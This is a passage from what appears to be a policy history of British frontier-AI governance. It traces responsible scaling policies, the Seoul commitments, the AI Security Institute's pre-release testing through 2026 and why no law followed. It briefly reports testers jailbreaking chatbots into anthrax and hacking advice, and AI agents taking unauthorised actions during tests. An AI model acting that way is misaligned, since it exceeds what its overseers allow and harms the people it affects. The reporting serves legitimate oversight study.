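Not all businesses wanted this focus either. PoliticsHome (2024) described a report by Global Counsel, a public affairs firm, which found that business figures, politicians and academics strongly criticised the government for putting frontier AI and existential risk ahead of more immediate problems. Ministers also worried about causing too much alarm. At a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit, Donelan said the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. She warned that the health service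 might not adopt the technology if the government did "terrify people too much".

Defenders of the companies can argue that executives who merely wanted to profit from fear would not have wanted outsiders to test their models for the dangers they described. This argument has some merit, since Clark's 2021 paper and DeepMind's paper on evaluating extreme risks both suggest that some people in the companies wanted such scrutiny. But in the June announcement, Hassabis asked for international cooperation and Amodei for "smart conversations". Neither asked for government testing, and their companies then refused to hand over the model weights.

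Warnings of extreme risk can lead to very different policies. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) described people who hoped the summit would get companies to "slow down, coordinate, and seek to control risks". Doing so could have cost the leading developers a great deal. Sunak instead announced that these companies had agreed to let governments test their models early, but did not explain how this differed from their June promise.

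## Company safety frameworks, from a nonprofit proposal to the Seoul commitments

Michelle Donelan wanted more from the companies attending the summit than access to their models. Speaking at Bletchley Park beforehand, she expected "some agreement with companies" on what she called responsible capability scaling, according to The Independent's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit*. Under this approach, a company would say in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would make it add safeguards or stop work, and would keep testing for those abilities as its models improved.

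The idea of company safety frameworks came from the nonprofit ARC Evals. It is easier to trace than most ideas because several of the people who used it wrote down where they got it. Eight months after ARC Evals published its proposal, sixteen companies signed a version of it in Seoul.

### The proposal

ARC Evals, which later became METR, published the idea on 26 September 2023. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it asked every leading developer to write a policy that answered five questions:

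- Which observations would suggest that it is unsafe to build more capable models?
- Which safeguards would contain the danger?
- How will the company catch early warning signs?
- Will it pause if it can't improve its safeguards quickly enough?
- How can outsiders check that it is keeping to the policy?

One of its examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to prevent anyone from getting this help from the model or stealing its weights. If the developer could not prevent this misuse, it should not let even its own staff use the model. If it could not secure the weights, it should stop developing models with that ability until it could. For a model that could cause human extinction, ARC Evals thought the pause in development might have to be indefinite.

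The proposal was meant to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were good enough, development would stop when a model became dangerous and otherwise continue. ARC Evals also allowed for a company to exceed its own limits if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks, but only after pressing hard for regulation and openly admitting that its own work was no longer safe.

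ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design". Chris Painter dated the idea to early 2023 in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). He is METR's policy director and helped with the original wording, so he is not a neutral source.

### Anthropic goes first

Anthropic's support for this account is more persuasive, because it published its own policy on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published the general proposal, and could have claimed the idea. Instead, Anthropic (2023) said it had written the policy "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" that framework. This evidence is close to conclusive, although crediting a nonprofit also made the policy look less self-serving.

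Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, based loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

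Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. To avoid overshooting, Anthropic aimed to set its warning threshold at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger starts at 6 units and the threshold is 1, a model that passes a test just below 1 will face its next test just below 4, still short of the dangerous level. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to do so.

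However, Anthropic set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results. If a model triggered a warning that Anthropic later judged too cautious, the company could write a new test and continue training. Changes to the policy required board approval, after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no government approval. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. It also assured customers that the policy would not affect its current products, so adopting it placed little burden on the company at first.

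### The government's menu

The British government was already in contact with the people behind the idea, since Christiano sat on the 2023 Taskforce's advisory board and ARC Evals was one of its partners. When METR wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties", its footnote cited a speech by Donelan, among others. Christiano also reviewed *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper on risks that UK officials prepared for the summit. None of this proves who brought responsible scaling to Donelan, but ARC Evals could reach her department directly and apparently did.

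In September, Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (UK government, 2023). On the same day, her officials published their own guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023). It covered nine processes, six of which many leading companies had already accepted in July in commitments to the White House. The first process in the guide, responsible capability scaling, was not one of those six.

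The British paper went further on outside checks than Anthropic had. It suggested that companies consult governments on their thresholds, tell them when a model reached one, and tell them again before releasing the model. It also recommended "external verification", for example by independent auditors, and giving outside testers versions of a model without its safeguards.

Other parts closely resemble Anthropic's policy. Both documents warn about "overshooting" a threshold and recommend a buffer. Both also call for board approval and for plans to limit disruption to customers during a pause. The resemblance doesn't show whether officials took these points from Anthropic or from ARC Evals, which had advised the company. Officials named no individual authors and credited research institutes, academics, companies and civil society collectively. Officials probably added at least one idea themselves,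 since the suggestion that companies reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" uses the language of British workplace safety law.

The paper set out the most demanding version of the idea, but nobody had to follow it. It was only a "potential menu", and officials wrote that companies "will be best placed to determine their applicability".

The companies' replies varied. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was "heartened" by the government's support, and repeated its promise to pause. OpenAI preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" because, it said, a model's abilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale. The Bletchley summit produced no joint agreement on scaling. A week later, Donelan told the Commons that she deserved credit for getting companies to publish their policies, but said of responsible capability scaling only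 that she had "been advocating" it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

Publishing a reply to the minister was also much easier than adopting a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all replied to Donelan, but only the first three had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

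### What the companies signed in Seoul

Donelan got her agreement on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. In the text, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and to explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme, a company that could not stay below them would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

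| Document | Who sets the thresholds | Outside checks | How a company can relax its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | The developer | "key stakeholders can verify" that it keeps its promises | If rivals are too dangerous and it has "exhausted other avenues" |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | The company | It publishes test results "where possible" | With board approval, or substantially in an "extreme emergency" |
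| UK government, October 2023 | The company, "in consultation with relevant external stakeholders", including governments | "external verification", such as independent audits | It chooses what to adopt from a "potential menu" |
| UK government, May 2024 | The company, "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" | It explains "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | Its approach "may evolve" if it gives public reasons |

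All four documents shared the main idea that a company had to name its thresholds beforehand, connect them to safeguards and be willing to stop. The Seoul commitments also gave companies that had never had such a policy a shared obligation to publish one by a deadline.

Outside checks became weaker in the Seoul commitments. Companies were to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved, so a company could comply by saying that none were. It could also withhold information from the public if publishing would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the commitments did not specify who would judge that.

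ARC Evals had also left developers to set the thresholds, so the Seoul commitments changed less in this respect than they appear to. The British paper had come closest to giving governments a part in setting them, which the Seoul commitments reduced to input "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments at the same summit agreed to develop shared thresholds, with companies using their own in the meantime, and to discuss proposals before the summit in France.

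No version included penalties, though ARC Evals had said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend its policies to replace regulation. When Computer Weekly asked about making the promises mandatory, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024)).

The published commitments do not name a drafter. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) credited the two governments with securing them. The announcement also quoted several safety advocates, whereas the one that launched the Institute had quoted none. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was "excited" that so many parties had agreed to set out red lines. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany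 them. OpenAI's Anna Makanju was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed, which also allowed companies to change their policies.

On the day the Seoul commitments were announced, Stein-Perlman (2024) summarised them in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* as the companies promising "to make responsible scaling policies". He thought this was more real than almost any other kind of commitment, but complained that hardly anyone checked what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them.

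### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By 9 December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025). Ten months after the deadline, therefore, at most 60 percent of the signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework, which was the easiest promise to check.

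The original sixteen did slightly better, with ten on METR's list. The list also includes Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the sixteen. The six missing from it are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The three companies at the centre of British policy had all published frameworks before they signed, so those frameworks can't be credited to the commitments. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are clearer successes. AISI had tried to speed up progress with an invitation-only conference on frameworks, which it announced in September 2024.

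A company can publish a framework without following it. In his 2025 talk, Painter worried that companies might release long evaluations that nobody outside read closely. He gave the example of OpenAI's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons. To support a claim that a model has stayed below a threshold, a company has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, not just report that it explored what the model can do.

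Companies also revised their policies, and Anthropic's had reached version 2.1 by March 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", so the promise depended on what it considered acceptable. The Seoul text allowed such revisions if the company explained them. An assessor would have to compare successive versions to tell whether a company had met its commitments or changed them.

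### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

The best-known accusation of a breach concerned Google DeepMind. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model, at the time. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google published a six-page card three weeks later, and that one AI governance specialist called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google described the model as a "preview" and said a fuller report would come with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June.

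On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties. PauseAI's members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights.

In their letter, the parliamentarians alleged that Google had broken the Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risks. The parliamentarians objected that the model card came late and lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google had also refused to confirm whether the Institute had tested the model. The parliamentarians called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments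 and the public".

They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for every future release. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and to say exactly when the testing took place.

Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its commitments. According to Nolan, it added that all its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the Institute and other outside testers. But a spokesperson told TIME that the Institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. Google's reply was accurate but left out this timing, the most important detail, because a test after release cannot affect the decision to release.

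It is harder to say whether Google broke the letter of its promise. The Seoul text required companies to assess risks before deployment, but it set no deadline for publishing each assessment's results and did not specify whether a public preview counted as deployment. It also defined a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it had its headquarters. The signatory was Google, an American company, so the text did not plainly oblige it to give the British Institute access. (The separate Bletchley agreement covered testing before release.) The strongest charge is that Google failed to explain how outsiders were involved, since for five months it would not say whether the Institute had tested the model. Google could still argue that a general description in its safety framework was enough, and the commitments did not appoint anyone to decide.

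Other companies faced similar complaints. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument relied on a gap in the commitments, which covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones and let companies judge which qualified. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the companies' continued cooperation with government testers as partly an attempt to avoid strict rules.

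### Advocates' idea, companies' terms

The documents suggest that advocates supplied the idea and companies decided how strong the commitments would be. Advocates influenced the agenda and, to a considerable extent, the content, since even the Seoul text follows ARC Evals' basic plan. But each company wrote its own thresholds and could refuse to sign if it disliked the text.

There is less evidence that the companies themselves removed the stronger provisions. No published draft shows a company deleting the independent audits that British officials had suggested. Ministers had presented those audits as optional months before Seoul, so they may never have intended to insist on them. It is safer to say that ministers let the companies choose which provisions to adopt.

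One objection is that ARC Evals was never very separate from the companies. Christiano had run a safety team at OpenAI. Barnes, in *ARC Evals new report*, described public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" on its policy, and Painter said METR "directly advises and helps many companies". The companies may have shaped the idea before anyone published it.

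The companies almost certainly shaped ARC Evals' proposal to some extent. ARC Evals wrote that it had designed the policies as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", and it would have known from working with the companies what they might accept. The proposal's exit clause looks like a concession to competition. But if the proposal had simply been the companies' own, it would probably not have included outside verification, a possibly indefinite pause and a call for regulation. Anthropic would also have had little reason to credit somebody else with the idea.

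Some advocates thought that ARC Evals had conceded too much. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a page on the forum LessWrong, lists essays such as "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". On 26 October 2023, the day before the British government published its paper, ARC Evals edited its proposal because readers worried that it seemed to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate global pause.

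The objection therefore qualifies the conclusion. Advocates had proposed both a pause and responsible scaling, and the companies adopted responsible scaling, which let them keep building. The companies' influence probably began before Seoul, when ARC Evals was working out what a company would be willing to sign.

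## Testing models before release, from the Bletchley agreement to 2026

A company that writes its own safety framework also decides whether its models comply with it. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak announced that governments would test new models too. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), he said that only the developers had tested them until then, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

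The Institute later tested several leading models before their release, but not others. In September 2026 the White House asked two of the companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had tested them.

### What the agreement committed anyone to do

The testing agreement is a chair's statement, in which the British government recorded the participants' conclusions. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but is not on the list.

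These leaders "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate. In its press release, the UK government said they had agreed to give governments a role in making sure somebody other than the developer tests frontier models for safety. It described the plan as covering tests before and after release. Governments also had a "shared ambition" to pay for more public testing, and would share results with each other "where relevant".

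The Bletchley agreement, which Axios called "non-binding", did not oblige companies to do anything, and it contained hardly any commitments that could have been made binding. No company promised to submit its future models to the Institute or to delay a launch until the results came back. A government could fulfil its "role" by checking that a company had hired a private tester.

The statement also refers to developers "within their countries", which may pair each government with its own companies. On that reading, Britain had a claim on Google DeepMind in London and a much weaker one on OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government took a similar view three years later.

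### Questions in February, no access in April

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies were asking how long the Institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. These were fair questions, because a developer can lose its lead if a release is delayed by a few weeks, and Sunak had answered neither when he announced the promise of access in June 2023. Ian Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, which was a firmer promise than the one in the Bletchley text, and that the Institute was putting that agreement into practice.

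In April, Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the Institute this access. Four people close to the matter said neither OpenAI nor Meta had, though both were about to launch new models. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March, also without a British test. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with the Institute on how such testing might function, and called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Clark had argued for government monitoring of AI since 2021, so he was probably describing real practical problems and not just making excuses.

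Engineers and lawyers could work through the difficulties Clark raised, but Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, questioned whether Britain should be testing American models at all. He said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

### The dispute over the promise

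After the Politico report, critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their promises. People who follow AI safety then argued online about whether the companies had made any. One sceptic could find only an ambiguous statement by Sunak, who had a motive to exaggerate his success, and the Bletchley text, which seemed worded to avoid committing the companies. The sceptic also worried that attacking companies for breaking promises they never made would give them less reason to keep the ones they did make.

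Another participant remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at the Institute, that the companies had made the commitment. Even if they hadn't, the participant argued, they must have known that people in government thought they had, and should have corrected them. Others replied that this is hard to do during a negotiation, and that a company might reasonably avoid contradicting a prime minister in public.

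Another person reported hearing privately, from people at the Institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the Politico article was "very wrong". The insiders said Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models, but they couldn't give details because such models are secret. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but later events give it some support. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 after the Institute had tested it, and the two had probably made a good deal of progress by April. Politico could still have been right about the particular models it named.

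The companies most likely gave Sunak's officials some kind of spoken assurance and never put it in a public document. In 2023 that suited both sides, because Sunak could announce early testing while the companies kept control over when it happened. It suited the Institute much less, because by 2024 its chair was relying on an agreement whose text did not support him. Safety advocates, who also wanted the tests, could not agree on whether there was a promise to enforce.

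### The first tests before release

TIME reported in January 2025 that the Institute had tested sixteen models, at least three of them before their public launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had each confirmed a pre-launch test in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third was Google's Gemini Ultra, and the evidence for that test came from three anonymous people, two of whom said it had found no significant new risks.

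The Institute also tested a version of Claude together with its American counterpart. They found that it was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards. Such results are useful to a government, but the Institute could not use them to stop a release. Geoffrey Irving said the science of testing was not yet strong enough to rule out all the risks.

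The Gemini Ultra test remained secret for about a year, so anyone counting tests in April 2024 would have missed it. Secrecy has also protected the companies. Google gave the Institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launching it in March 2025, and it took five months and a parliamentary letter for the timing to become public. In January 2026 the government refused to say which models the Institute sees. The refusal may have been necessary to keep the companies' trust, but it prevents outsiders from working out what share of new models the Institute tests before release.

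### From the Mythos preview to Mythos 5.1

The scheme worked best in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The Institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

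One of its tests simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Mythos preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. This time it did not give the Institute the model before launch, although the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that Washington would become the only place that reviewed frontier models. The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson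 pointed out that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

The record casts doubt on the Financial Times's description of this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the Institute before launch.

| Release | Model | Did the Institute test it first? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google's Gemini Ultra | Yes | Three anonymous sources |
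| March 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 | No | Politico's report, which insiders disputed |
| June 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Anthropic's launch documents |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Yes | OpenAI's launch documents |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, only afterwards | A Google DeepMind spokesperson |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos preview | Yes, though it had no general release | The Institute's published findings |
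| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | No | The Financial Times |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unclear | Press reports that neither company confirmed |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest counterexample, unless one accepts Google's description of it as a preview. The newspaper may have meant that no developer had deliberately refused before. Even so, the 2026 case was more serious than the earlier gaps. In 2024 the Institute was new and the companies were still working out how testing would work. By September 2026 they had been doing the tests for two years, and Anthropic had given the Institute an earlier version of the same model.

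### Was it Anthropic or the White House?

Anthropic gave no public reason, and for three weeks the decision appeared to be its own. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. Donald Trump had met Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister since July, at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

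According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding security flaws, since its first testers may learn about weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. A senior American official also gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

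The request may not explain Mythos 5.1. The model came out more than three weeks before the story, and the published accounts do not give the date of the request. The Institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so British testing was not completely banned in early September. American agencies may have finished with Astra sooner.

But most of the evidence suggests that the restriction came from the US government. In its announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access. Anthropic would have had little to coordinate if the decision had been purely its own. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so Anthropic was probably not singling out Britain.

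The company also had good reason to treat a request as an order. In June the US government had imposed export restrictions that cut off foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. By July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

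The scope of the request is less clear. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the White House's request to cover these models and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions before publication. Stan reported only that Anthropic seemed to have complied so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example.

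When the companies refused to hand over their model weights in 2023, officials could negotiate with them. In 2026, a company could be willing to let the Institute test its model but be unable to because another government objected. Companies could still refuse testing, but the White House could now block it too, and British ministers had even less to bargain with there. TIME had already suggested in January 2025 that the American institute might be better placed to secure "unilateral access" to the most powerful models "should it come to that".

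Observers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". McBride argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British testing institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If Brundage is right, American testing does not fully replace British testing.

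Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make testing compulsory. But a British law might not have helped much in this case. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

### Access restored

According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the Institute early access without getting into trouble. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the Institute would keep testing the most powerful models before their release.

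Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, though the Institute may not have missed every model released in that time.

Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and the Telegraph credited his lobbying. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Ministers have an obvious interest in giving this account, and the White House may have had its own reasons for changing its mind. But the published accounts do not credit either the companies or the safety advocates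 with settling the matter. The American government had become more important than either group in deciding who could test the most advanced models.

Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome was. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the Institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggested that it also help build up Britain's private testing firms and do more research on verifying what AI developers are doing, which depends less on seeing models early.

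### What the voluntary scheme delivered

Despite these weaknesses, the Institute was testing unreleased models within months of its creation, although it had no statutory powers and no law then required the tests. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, whereas its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that were somewhat similar to Britain's approach, so the Institute may have had some influence in Washington too.

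The Star reported that the Institute had also found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. While a reporter watched, four of its staff got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax after a program had sent it thousands of automated questions. They had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice.

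Xander Davies, who leads this team, said that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the department's annual report, the Institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Finding a fault before release is more useful than finding it later, because the developer can repair it before anyone uses it to do harm. A friendly inspector might also learn more than a hostile one, since engineers tend to be more open with people who are helping them.

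Most of this evidence comes from the Institute and its parent department, which both want the scheme to look successful. TIME noted that the Institute often publishes neither its results nor whether the companies acted on them, citing security and commercial reasons. Its staff also receive no information about how the companies train their models. Davies is probably right that companies fix many of the faults, but outsiders cannot check how many, or how well. TIME also raised the possibility that the Institute is a taxpayer-funded helper to companies worth billions.

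The Institute's need for goodwill could also make it reluctant to embarrass a company. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid wanting to preserve relationships with the developers "in a purely voluntary regime". Even so, in August 2026 the Institute reported that AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 the next month, but this is unlikely to have been retaliation, because OpenAI had received the same criticism and still let the Institute test GPT-6 Astra.

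### The Institute's letter to the Prime Minister

The Institute's knowledge of these models has also allowed it to advise Downing Street. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

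Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said that humans had to remain in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in the transcript that Byrne (2026), a Labour member of the committee, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, those words are Burnham's own comment on the letter. The passage he had just read out called the prospect highly uncertain, so his comment made the Institute's warning sound somewhat stronger than it was.

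This looks like agenda influence by a body that safety researchers had helped to build. Burnham told the committee that the Institute was "a global asset" and credited Sunak for it. But he had also spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and his office said he planned to talk to Sam Altman soon. He told the committee that his intervention had come from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from the Institute, and that some in the industry had asked for action.

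In September, Amodei had publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier", and his company had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. He may well have meant what he said, if the White House was behind the decision to skip the test. But the companies and the Institute were now giving the Prime Minister much the same warning, so the Prime Minister's speech is poor evidence of which of them persuaded him.

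One of Burnham's four principles was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. Embedding them would give testers a much closer view than the Institute got in 2023. They would also be working on the companies' premises, mostly in the United States, and could stay only as long as the companies and the US government allowed it.

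## Why Britain did not pass a law on frontier AI

Anthropic broke no British law when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without a British test, because Britain had no law on frontier AI. It might have had one by then, since Rishi Sunak's government had accepted in February 2024 that binding rules might become necessary, and Labour had promised them in its manifesto four months later.

In 2023 almost all the companies and safety advocates said publicly that they wanted regulation, even though the companies would have had to obey it. They disagreed about what it should require, who should enforce it and how soon it should come.

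### What each group asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. His company, OpenAI, asked Britain for much less. A House of Lords inquiry had asked whether Britain needed further regulation and what it should look like. OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), submitted in December 2023, called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety" but named no British law, regulator or licence.

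OpenAI wanted more research on measuring dangerous abilities, so that policymakers could decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations". It also wanted independent experts to test its systems for faults, and countries to coordinate their rules. It thought outside assessments should inform its decisions "at least in part", which left the company to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI was far more definite about copyright, where British law could directly affect its business. It wrote that nobody could train the leading models of the time without copyrighted material, and that copyright law did not forbid doing so.

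Microsoft went further than OpenAI had in London. In its May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, it proposed licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system to a single AI regulator. A central body would advise existing regulators, much as the British white paper had proposed. Anthropic wanted developers to report large training runs to the government and disclose how they had tested their models. Google and Anthropic were addressing the US Commerce Department, so their proposals are only indirect evidence of what either company wanted from Britain.

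Markus Anderljung and his co-authors made the advocates' fullest proposal in a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. They wanted safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a regulator with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. ControlAI, a London campaign group, went much further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), proposing that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years.

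| Group | What it asked for in 2023–24 | How far this would bind developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Existing regulators, advised by a central body | Little beyond existing law |
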